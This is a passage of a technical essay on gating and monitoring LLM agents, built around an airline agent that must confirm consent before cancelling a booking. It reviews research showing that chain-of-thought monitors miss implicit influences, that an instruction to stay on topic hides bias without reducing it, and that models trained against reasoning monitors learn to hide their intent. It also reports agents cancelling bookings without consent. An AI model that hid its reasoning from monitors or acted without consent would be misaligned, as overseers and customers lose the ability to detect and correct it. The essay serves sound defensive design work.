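The differences in tasks passed are small enough to be due to chance. The zeros follow from the design, because the study used the same keyword test to open the gate and to count violations. The rate at which the standard agents broke a rule in their instructions is more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of these changes, and in 47 cases the customer had objected or had confirmed nothing.

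With cooperative customers, neither Haiku agent made an unconfirmed change, so a company that tests only with polite simulated customers could miss the problem. A company could also miss it by relying on the benchmark's score. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation received full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

The agent would have to ask again after "fine, whatever works". But the test would accept a qualified yes, like PCAS's keyword lists. A yes to any question, such as whether the customer has insurance, would also unlock every tool that changes the database until her next message. Sikaroudi calls the test a crude substitute for consent and recommends a structured confirmation such as a button.

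### Records that the agent's model writes

Many facts don't justify interrupting the customer with a button. A designer may let the agent's model record them, as Badhe and colleagues do in SKILL.state. At each step, the model reads only its instructions, the current record and the latest message or tool result. It writes its reasoning, a patch to the record and an action. The software checks the patch, merges it into the record and runs the action, then discards the reasoning. After the customer's last message, the output might be:

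```json
{
  "state_patch": {"customer_agreed": true, "open_question": null},
  "action": "cancel_reservation K7QX2M"
}
```

The first entry sets a field, and `null` deletes one. Badhe and colleagues designed this mainly to keep prompts short in long tasks. In a simulated warehouse with 200 events, Gemini 3 Flash took the right action 94% of the time with SKILL.state and 74% with a growing transcript, and it used about 122,000 tokens instead of 2.6 million. Short prompts alone don't explain the gain, because on 100 events a prose summary held to roughly the same length scored 52%, compared with 94% for SKILL.state. SKILL.state also passed 32.4% of τ-bench's airline tasks, against 21.8% to 28.1% for three methods that kept some of the conversation.

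Smaller models had trouble maintaining the record. Gemma 4 31B scored only 42% on 100 events, and in 68% of its errors it had overwritten or dropped existing fields. The software rejects a malformed patch and has the model try again, but the patch above is well formed, so the software would accept it even if the customer had been talking only about the gift card. The next prompt would contain `customer_agreed: true` without the words that led to it.

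Badhe and colleagues name three settings in which a record can't replace the history:

1. Nobody knows in advance which fields the task will need. An airline could face this after an unusual disruption, when customers raise problems that its schema doesn't cover.
2. An early message matters, but its importance becomes clear only later. If the schema has no field for refund preferences, the question about the gift card is gone by the time the customer writes "fine, whatever works".
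3. The task is about the history itself, such as an audit or an explanation of a past action. A reviewer who wants to know whether the customer agreed needs her words and the proposal she was answering.

All three apply to consent, so the program still needs its own copy of the full trace. The record can also miss changes made by others. In one warehouse test, someone cancelled an order without the agent's knowledge, and every method, including SKILL.state, failed to recover.

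### Typed obligations from the user's request

A model can also write its entries in a fixed vocabulary so that trusted code can check them. *CaMeLoT* does this for requirements in the user's request. The agent writes its whole plan as a restricted Python program. Before any tool runs, a program called a model checker tests every path through the plan against temporal rules, some from a security policy and others from the request.

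To extract the latter, a language model chooses from ten types of obligation and fills in the names of tools. One type states that a tool must run on every path, another that it may run only after a different tool, and another that only the listed side effects may occur. In simplified form, an obligation for the airline could be:

```
precedence(first="confirm_with_customer", then="cancel_reservation")
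```

Trusted code rejects any obligation that is malformed or mentions a tool that doesn't exist. It translates the others into computation tree logic, which is related to LTL but can also express that an event remains possible on some path. The example becomes "on every path, whenever `cancel_reservation` is called, `confirm_with_customer` has already been called". If the plan breaks this rule, the checker returns a path that violates it, and the model uses that path to repair the plan.

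Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted exactly the required state-changing tools for 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, or 88 if actions it correctly marked as conditional are counted. Every obligation it proposed passed the trusted code's check, including those for the tasks it got wrong. The check guarantees that an obligation is well formed, but not that the user asked for it.

Without the typed forms, GPT-4.1 nano produced valid formulas only 182 times out of 655. It often failed because it invented names. Haiku wrote 493 valid formulas out of 494 without the typed forms, so they matter most for weaker models. They also help reviewers, because `precedence` is easier to read than a formula in temporal logic.

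In 20 controlled cases, the extracted rules blocked every bad plan and allowed every good one. The researchers wrote those plans by hand to isolate the extraction step, so the result doesn't show how the method performs on plans from a model. The method only partly suits Rule B, because before execution it can check that a plan includes a confirmation step but not what the customer will answer.

### Storing the source of each value

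If a model has to interpret a person's answer, the record can at least preserve the basis for the interpretation. *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) proposes this for agents that sell products on websites. The record stores each value with the turn that supports it and notes whether the visitor stated it explicitly. A correction replaces the old value, an unknown field stays unknown, and an inferred preference must not silently become a confirmed fact. The white paper is connected with a company's product and specifies the design without testing it.

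For the airline, a record in this style could be:

```python
record = {
    "refund_method": {
        "value": "gift card", "source_message": 4, "basis": "stated"},
    "customer_agreed": {
        "value": True, "source_message": 6, "basis": "inferred"},
}

def may_cancel(record):
    field = record["customer_agreed"]
    return field["value"] is True and field["basis"] == "stated"
```

The function returns false, so the agent has to ask again. A model still decides whether the reply counts as stated or inferred, and it can get this wrong. But code can use the source number to confirm that the customer wrote message 6 and that it came after the proposal in message 5. This check would reject a "yes" planted in a tool result, or one that the model wrongly found in the customer's first request. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar benefit when they linked each payee to the lookup that produced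 it.

A reviewer can use the source number to find message 6, as with TRAC's witness. If the customer then writes "actually, wait", the software can set the value to false and record message 7 as its source. As with LeanGuard's confirmations, something must first recognise that message as a withdrawal.

### Costs of a typed record

Someone has to design the fields, though this can take little work when many tasks share a structure. Badhe and colleagues used the same five fields for 100 computer-security challenges, including the hypotheses the agent had tested and the files it was using. For Rule B, the airline would have to decide what counts as one proposal, which events cancel a yes and who may write each field. Zhang and colleagues avoid this work by compiling the structure from the user's request, but this introduces the extraction errors they measured.

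A typed record can add little to token use. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-235B, the two gates used no more tokens than the raw transcript, even counting the matcher, because the directives led to shorter replies. The checklist used 34% to 58% more tokens than the transcript because the software added it to every message.

A strict protocol can make the conversation rigid. With Haiku, the standard agent succeeded in 13 task-runs where the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after she repeatedly refused to say yes. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needs a clear yes and to ask again. With this instruction, the Concordat agent running on GPT-4.1 transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent, but nobody has tested the same model with and without the instruction.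 Removing tools during a conversation can also confuse a model, as in an early run where the model treated a correct result as suspect because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list.

Fields also lose information their designer didn't foresee. A customer might write "yes, if the refund arrives before Friday", and a field that holds only true or false can't record the condition. A third value such as "conditional" would let the software keep the gate closed and have the agent or a staff member resolve the question. The designer could find such cases by checking past conversations for replies that fit none of the allowed values.

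The most serious weakness arises when the agent being checked writes the record. The table compares four possible writers of `customer_agreed`.

| Who or what writes the field | Entry after "fine, whatever works" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, by pressing a button | None until she presses it | Needs a screen and an extra step, and she may press without reading |
| A keyword test on her message | No consent | Accepts "yes, but not that one" |
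| A separate model that reads the exchange | Depends on its interpretation | Can misread the reply or be fooled by planted text |
| The agent's own model | Depends on its interpretation | The mistake that leads to the improper call can also fill the field |

The last option has the same weakness as Agent-C's `action_confirmed`, because the gate checks only the agent's own claim. A separate model can make the same mistake, but it has no task to finish. For an irreversible action such as cancelling K7QX2M, the button is worth the extra step if the airline's channel supports it. The agent's own model can record facts where a mistake does little harm, such as whether the customer prefers email or a text message.

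## State that appears only in the model's reasoning

Some rules depend on facts that never appear in the conversation or a record. One rule in the airline's audit was that the agent must never recommend a fare because it earns the airline more. Suppose a customer asks for a flight to Boston, and the search tool returns a $310 fare and a $340 fare, along with the airline's profit on each. The agent recommends the $340 fare and writes that it has the shorter layover. The agent may have chosen that fare for the layover or for the profit, and the customer would see the same message either way.

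Whether a monitor can find the reason depends on whether the model wrote it down and how much of that text the airline receives. The model may have written it in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer or action. The provider may return that text in full, only a summary of it, or nothing. The profit may also have influenced the choice without the model mentioning it in any text.

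### Restating rules about reasons

Before trying to read the model's reasoning, a designer can check whether the rule requires it. Many rules about purposes, plans and assumptions have a version that refers only to actions.

| Original rule | Hidden state it needs | Version over actions | Weakness of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recommend a fare because it earns the airline more | The agent's purpose | Recommend the cheapest fare that meets the customer's stated needs | Rules out a dearer fare that suits her better |
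| Don't cancel the old flight unless you are going to book the new one | The agent's plan | Book the new flight before cancelling the old one | She briefly holds two bookings |
| Don't treat a guess about the fare rules as a fact | An assumption | Read this ticket's fare rules before quoting a refund | The agent can read the rules and still misquote them |

For the fare rule, the airline could also remove the profit figures from the search results so the agent can't act on them. A rule against deliberately giving a weak answer is harder to restate, because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can produce the same text.

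If the profit figures have to stay, the airline can test whether they influence recommendations across many searches. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of test, which was applied to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. The software generates pairs of applications that differ in one detail, then checks whether the decisions differ systematically and whether the model's reasoning cites that detail. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer, it approved applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor. The airline could similarly swap the profits of two fares and count how often the recommendation moves to the fare that is now more profitable. This would show whether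 profit influences recommendations overall, but not whether it decided the recommendation to a particular customer.

### Two secret words and one dialogue

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about agents with hidden state. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and a player guesses its letters. The theorem concerns a host that bases each reply only on the public dialogue, as a chat model does when the surrounding program discards the model's reasoning after every turn.

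A good host needs hidden-state consistency, meaning every reply is correct for a single word fixed at the start. It also needs public underdetermination, meaning at least two words still fit the dialogue until the rules of the game settle the answer. The theorem is that a host without private memory can't guarantee both.

Suppose the secret word in a game of Hangman is either CAKE or LAKE, and the player has already guessed A, K and E, so the dialogue shows `_ A K E`. If the player now guesses C, the host must fill in the first letter if the secret is CAKE and answer that there is no C if it is LAKE. But the host sees only the dialogue, which is the same in both cases, so it fills in the C with the same probability, q. Consistency requires q to be 1 for CAKE and 0 for LAKE, which is impossible. Flipping a coin doesn't help, because the host would then be wrong half the time with either word.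 Writing the secret in the chat would let the host answer consistently, but it would also reveal the word to the player.

The argument assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A host that used CAKE in every game would be consistent without memory. So would a host that made up its word during the game, if its final word only had to fit its answers. The theorem requires replies that match whichever word the host chose at the start.

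Baldelli and colleagues tested this by stopping each game after four turns and copying the dialogue into several branches. In one branch they asked the host to reveal its secret word. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that fit the dialogue. The host passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. The table shows the share of 50 games that each host passed.

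| Host | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dialogue only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Keeps all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Rewrites short private notes every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Four existing memory systems, which retrieve passages from earlier dialogue, passed at most 14% of the games. The private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning used. The same note-keeping method was less reliable in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The method passed between 18% and 96% of those sessions, depending on the model.

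The theorem is about agents, but its argument also implies a limit on monitors. This is an inference, not a result that Baldelli and colleagues prove. Suppose the host does keep private notes, and a monitor that reads only the dialogue has to name the secret at `_ A K E`. A game with CAKE in the notes and a game with LAKE in the notes give the monitor identical input, so it can't tell them apart. If the two words are equally likely, even the best monitor is right only half the time. For a dialogue H and possible hidden states s, the limit is:

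```
accuracy given H  <=  the largest P(s | H) over all s
```

A stronger model can estimate these probabilities better but can't exceed the limit. Kang and colleagues' theorem about tool calls has the same form, with the tool call replacing the dialogue. In that case, reading the conversation could supply the missing information. Here the monitor already has the conversation, so identifying the agent's reason requires something else, such as the reasoning or private notes that the agent writes into a typed record.

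The limit is less severe when the dialogue contains hints. If the customer had asked for the cheapest fare and the agent still recommended the more expensive one, profit would become a more likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to what a customer means. If she would write "fine, whatever works" whether or not she agreed to the cancellation, no labeller can tell from those words whether she agreed, and the agent has to ask her.

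### What model providers return

A company that runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning text the model writes. OpenAI's guide to its open-weight models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, advises developers to keep the reasoning while the model makes tool calls and to drop it after the final answer. A monitor therefore needs its own copy of the reasoning before the program deletes it.

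Deployers see less of the reasoning from OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that covers GPT-5.5, says the reasoning isn't visible through the API, the interface through which a company's software calls the model. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the company exposes reasoning only as a summary, for safety, and discards the original after each turn. OpenAI also offers encrypted reasoning, which a deployer's software can pass back to the model but can't read.

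Anthropic never returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Its developer documentation describes one setting that returns a summary and another that returns an empty field. The empty field is the default on many models, so a company may have to change the setting before its monitor receives a summary.

Summaries can also be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed that its o3 model sometimes returned none, particularly when the request included tools. Agents nearly always use tools, so a gate that required a summary from o3 would have blocked some calls regardless of what the agent was doing. By the time of that reply, OpenAI had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models.

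### How often reasoning reveals an influence

Even full reasoning text helps a monitor only if it mentions what drove the action. Most recent studies of this build on a set of tests from OpenAI researchers, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes the three types of test. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, confirm that the model's behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can tell why from the reasoning. In a process test, the model solves problems that have a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor has to identify which route it took. An outcome-property test checks whether the reasoning reveals a known property of the output, such as cheating.

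Many of these studies report a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports that the OpenAI tests gave overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

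Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that many existing tests make monitoring look easier than it is, because the prompt tells the model to hide something and the model often mentions that instruction in its reasoning. They compared two ways of delivering the same influence to seven models. In the explicit form, the user told the model to act on a detail and conceal that it had done so. In the implicit form, the detail appeared only in passing, as when a user choosing between two flights mentions that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices.

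The monitor, based on GPT-5, was told which detail to look for. The table gives the share of changed answers for which it detected the influence. The last column gives the share when an ordinary-looking instruction to stay on topic was added, such as one to focus on price, timing and convenience.

| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with instruction to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% | 5% |
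| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The task closest to the fare recommendation has one of the lowest detection rates. On that task, the instruction to focus on practical factors barely reduced how often the detail changed the model's choice, so it mainly removed the evidence of the detail's influence. An airline that adds a similar sentence to its agent's instructions could make the agent look less biased without reducing its bias.

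The monitor agreed with human labels in 88.3% of 120 cases, so its mistakes probably don't explain a gap this large. For the three Claude models, the API returned only summaries, so the monitor may have missed some influences that appeared in the full text.

### When the task requires the reasoning

These failures may occur because the model had determined its answer before it started writing, and the reasoning only justified that answer. If so, reasoning should be more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer.

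Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by splitting the detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One company operated the airline, another handled its baggage, and a regulator had fined the baggage company for withholding overtime pay. The model had to connect the facts before they could influence its choice. On everyday choices, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. Claude Sonnet and Opus had to write out the connections only when the chain reached 15 links, compared with 6 for the other models. Stronger models may therefore be able to use more complicated facts without writing about them.

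Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found failures even where the model had almost no chance of answering correctly without reasoning. In their main example, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from a patient's details. The researchers removed one detail at a time and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. From this they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced:

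```
minimum share = (rate with the detail - rate without it) / rate with the detail
```

If the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, then at least 20% (0.10 / 0.50) of its correct answers to prompts that give the patient's sex depend on that information. If the model's reasoning reveals the main influences on its answers, the reasoning should mention the patient's sex in at least 20% of those correct answers.

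The measured minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field about the drug thyroxine. The reasoning almost never cited either as a factor, although it often repeated all the patient's details at the start. To find out how each detail affected the answer, the researchers took reasoning written without the detail and added the detail to the prompt just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the reasoning text, even though that text almost never cited the details as factors.

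The tasks were harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so the failure rates may not apply to misconduct or to larger models. The method also can't identify which individual answers a detail influenced.

Studies with more favourable results often measure something different. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several frontier models did well on both. But an explanation can be complete in this sense and still omit what determined the decision. "The $340 fare has a shorter layover" is enough to justify the recommendation, even if the profit was the real reason. The paper presents its measure as a complement to tests on models that try to evade monitoring.

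### Reasoning as a warning signal

Reasoning can still reveal problems that the actions don't. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied models that cheated on programming tasks. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland's summary, a monitor that read the reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only the actions. When cancelling K7QX2M, the agent might write in its reasoning, "She may only mean the gift card, but I'll go ahead." That doubt is a good reason to stop and ask her, but it doesn't appear in the tool call or the conversation.

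The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose profit sways one fare recommendation in ten, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 16% of the swayed recommendations, as in the everyday choices above, then when it raises no alarm, the chance that profit swayed the recommendation falls only from 10% to 8.5%. If it catches 62%, the chance falls to about 4%.

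A gate can therefore use reasoning to become stricter but shouldn't need it to open:

```python
def gate(state, reasoning):
    if not rule_b(state):
        return "block"
    if reasoning and ai_expresses_doubt(reasoning):
        return "ask_customer"
    return "allow"
```

If the provider returns no reasoning, Rule B still applies in full. If the agent writes that the customer has clearly agreed, that statement can't open the gate, and shouldn't, because it has the same weakness as `action_confirmed`. The function that looks for doubt should use a model instead of a keyword search, because the agent often mentions a factor in its reasoning only to dismiss it.

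Using the signal to train the agent could make the signal less reliable. Baker and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions. A company that fine-tunes its own agent should therefore avoid rewarding it for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag.

The signal can also weaken when a provider releases a new model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that relies on warnings from the reasoning should remeasure their detection rate after each model change.

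Future designs could move more of the reasoning out of the text. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times so it can do more computation without writing more words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. However, a new architecture doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma, which generates text differently from the standard Gemma model, was similarly monitorable in tests even though it wrote less reasoning.

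### Reading the model's activations

When nobody has written a fact down, the only place left to look for it is in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four answers a model would eventually give. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer early in the reasoning, long before a monitor reading the text could. The gap was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

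Some probes target tool use, which is closer to what a gate needs. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) includes a probe for unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B. Its average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.083 using activations from the end of the prompt and 0.676 using those from the end of the reasoning. The decision to make an unnecessary call seems to form during the reasoning, so a probe that runs too early misses it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes two probes, one for whether the agent needs a tool and one for how risky its next call is. The program could block the call or ask for approval when the estimated risk is high.

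These probes predict a few categories that researchers chose and labelled in advance. None extracts a fact such as whether the customer agreed to cancel K7QX2M, and a probe for that would need many labelled examples of consent and refusal. It would also show at most how the model had interpreted her reply, and that interpretation could be wrong. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so an airline that uses a hosted model through an ordinary API can't run such a probe itself.

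## Measuring extraction errors and acting under uncertainty

A labeller, a probe, or a model that fills in a typed record can misjudge whether the customer consented. An airline can't use published accuracy figures to predict how often its own check will fail, because those figures come from other conversations and rules, and often from older models. It has to measure the errors on its own sessions, then decide what the gate should do when the result is uncertain.

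### Testing from raw text to verdict

An end-to-end test starts with the raw conversation and finishes with the gate's verdict.

1. Collect real sessions in which the agent tried to change a booking. Two people separately record whether the agent described the change and whether the customer agreed to it. They may answer "can't tell", and a third person settles disagreements.
2. Run the same sessions through the labeller, the state dictionary and the gate. Nobody supplies a value by hand, as the first benchmark for Agent Behavioral Contracts did.
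3. Count the errors for each proposition and each rule, separately for false yeses and missed yeses.
4. Add difficult cases that are rare in ordinary sessions.
5. Repeat the test whenever the labeller's model, its prompt, the agent's model or the policy changes.

For the fourth step, the airline could write cases like these:

| Kind of case | Text | Correct value of `customer_agreed` |
|---|---|---|
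| Paraphrase | "Go for it" | True |
| Sarcasm | "Oh sure, keep half my money, why not" | Unknown |
| Correction | "Yes. Actually, wait, is that both flights?" | False |
| Other language | "Vale, cancélala" (Spanish for "OK, cancel it") | True |
| Injected text | A tool result that reads "the customer has confirmed" | False |

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, shows why the direction of errors matters. Three people labelled 200 responses by whether the agent had abstained, and all three agreed on 91.5%. The LLM judge differed from the majority on only four responses, but in all four it reported an abstention that the majority didn't see. For Rule B, four errors would mean either four annoyed customers or four bookings cancelled without consent, depending on their direction.

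Improper attempts are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. The airline can label every attempt that the gate blocked and a random sample of those it allowed, then weight the two groups by their true sizes. Small samples still leave wide uncertainty, since a labeller that makes no errors on 100 cases could have a true error rate of about 3%.

Running each case more than once also helps. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of labels, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness.

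### Error counts for Rule B

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents attempt 10,000 cancellations, 300 of them without the customer's consent. The labeller wrongly marks 5% of those 300 as having consent, misses the consent in 2% of the other 9,700, and makes no other errors.

| | Customer agreed | Customer had not agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate allows | 9,506 | 15 | 9,521 |
| Gate blocks | 194 | 285 | 479 |

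Fifteen unauthorised cancellations go through, and the gate blocks 194 valid ones, about 40% of its 479 blocks. The labeller rarely misses a real consent, but cancellations with consent outnumber those without it by 32 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces many wrong blocks.

Accuracy alone, the measure Alamdari and colleagues report for their labellers, would not show most of this. The labeller here is 97.9% accurate, but a program that always answered "yes" would be 97% accurate and would never stop anything.

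The labeller's raw output also gives a misleading picture of the agent. It reports that 4.8% of attempts lack consent, when the true figure is 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns of this bias and recommends measuring both error rates on cases that people have also labelled. The airline can then correct the raw figure:

```
true consent rate = (observed yes rate - false yes rate)
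                    / (true yes rate - false yes rate)
                  = (0.9521 - 0.05) / (0.98 - 0.05)
                  = 0.97
```

The correction is only as accurate as the measured error rates. If the airline found 15 errors in 300 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the false-yes rate would run from about 3% to 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing such intervals and warns against reusing one set of human labels for several models without justification. If the airline replaces the agent's model, the new agent may word its proposals differently, so the same labeller can have different error rates.

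Retries can raise the number of improper cancellations that get through. If the agent repeats each blocked call twice and the labeller's errors are independent, about 43 of the 300 get through instead of 15. The gate should therefore keep the same decision until the customer sends a new message.

### False yeses over a long session

The danger grows when one "yes" satisfies a rule for good, as in TRAC's simple version of Rule B. Suppose the labeller has a 1% chance of a false yes at each turn, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one in 50 turns is:

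```
1 - (1 - 0.01)^50  = 39.5%
1 - (1 - 0.001)^50 =  4.9%
```

The second line applies if the rate per turn is 0.1%. Tying each yes to one proposal also helps, because only the replies to that proposal count. With two such replies and a 1% rate, the chance is about 2%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer who starts every message with "OK, so" may fool the labeller repeatedly, while most customers never do. Errors then cluster in a few sessions, so fewer than 39.5% of sessions contain a false release. An attacker can raise the figure by trying new wording until something works. If the average rate over ordinary sessions is 1% at every turn, the chance of at least one false yes in a session is between 1% and 50%, whatever the dependence between turns. To find the actual figure, the airline has to count sessions with a false release instead of multiplying the rates for single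 turns.

### A gate that reads permission from the conversation

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a check similar to Rule B. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the user has authorised a risky command. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, examines each command first. If it flags one, the model considers the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides.

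| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Attempts allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The extra reasoning removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. These are the company's own figures.

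In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt didn't fix the problem without unacceptable trade-offs.

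The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An airline can't copy this input exactly, because a reply like "fine, whatever works" can't be understood without the agent's proposal. The airline could use software to write the proposal from the reservation record, which would give the classifier the context without the agent's arguments.

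### A third value for missing facts

The original `rule_b` returns false both when the customer has refused and when nobody knows what she wants. A third value separates the two cases:

```python
def rule_b(state):
    facts = [state["change_described"], state["customer_agreed"]]
    if False in facts:
        return False
    if None in facts:
        return None      # unknown
    return True
```

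The rest of the software has to preserve this value, including when a rule negates it. Some monitoring engines can't represent uncertainty. For one event in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a framework with four possible verdicts gave a qualified verdict, while the two-valued engine MonPoly reported a definite violation.

When the value is unknown, the gate can fail open, fail closed, ask the customer or send the case to staff. The choice depends partly on whether the airline can undo the action.

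| Situation | Can the airline undo the action? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer may want the agent to hold a seat for an hour | Yes, the hold expires | Fail open and log the call |
| The customer may have agreed to cancel K7QX2M | Not if someone else buys the seat | Ask her |
| Her insurance may or may not cover her reason | Only by reclaiming the refund | Send the case to staff, since she can't settle what the policy covers |
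| The labeller is down | Depends on the call | Fail closed for cancellations, or show a confirmation button |

An outage needs its own response because it affects every session at once, and an attacker who could cause one could choose the moment.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that the customer agreed. If the gate can only allow or refuse, the expected costs are:

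```
allowing: (1 - p) * cost of a wrong cancellation
refusing:      p  * cost of a wrong refusal
```

Allowing is cheaper when:

```
p > wrong cancellation / (wrong cancellation + wrong refusal)
```

If a wrong cancellation costs $400 and a wrong refusal costs $50 (again, invented figures), the gate should allow the call when p is above 400/450, or about 89%.

If asking the customer costs $2 in time and irritation and always settles the matter, it is cheaper than allowing the call when (1 - p) × $400 exceeds $2, or p is below 99.5%. It is cheaper than refusing when p × $50 exceeds $2, or p is above 4%. The gate should therefore refuse below 4%, ask between 4% and 99.5%, and allow above that. If the airline could reverse a wrong cancellation for $5, the gate should allow the call from 60%.

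The earlier table is enough to estimate p without a confidence score. The customer had actually agreed in 9,506 of the 9,521 cases labelled "yes", or 99.8%, so the gate should allow the call in these cases. For the 479 cases labelled "no", she had agreed in 194, or about 40%, so the gate should ask her. This policy costs $6,000 for the 15 wrong cancellations and $958 for the 479 questions. Asking every customer would cost $20,000, and having no check would cost $120,000.

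Whether the gate should ask depends on how often consent is missing. If a worse agent or an attack raised the share of improper attempts from 3% to 15%, p after a "yes" would fall to 99.1%, and the gate should ask every time. The airline should therefore track that share as well as the labeller's error rates.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a rule with a similar form. The software allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimated bound on unobserved risk by a safety margin. The risk has three parts: changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups, and sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time. Misread consent isn't among them, although the framework allows additional terms. The paper supports separating what is known at a gate from what isn't, but it leaves empirical tests to later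 work, so it gives the airline no tested way to estimate p.

### Judges that abstain

A vague reply should get a lower p than the average "yes", so a score for each reply would be useful, but a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had models predict which of two answers people would prefer. It aimed for 90% agreement with people on a set of summaries and accepted GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever the model's confidence was at least 90%. This met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), the same approach with GPT-4 missed an 85% target in every run on two of four datasets.

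Jung and colleagues instead set the threshold using 500 examples labelled by people. Their method starts with the most confident verdicts and lowers the threshold step by step, computing an upper confidence bound on the error rate and stopping before it exceeds the target rate. If a cheap model isn't confident enough, a stronger one judges the case, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains. This met the target in 90.8% of splits but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases. On a separate dataset of chatbot answers, people disagreed with each other more about the cases where the system abstained, so the abstentions partly reflected ambiguity in the cases themselves. The models are old, but the procedure works with any model that produces a useful confidence score.

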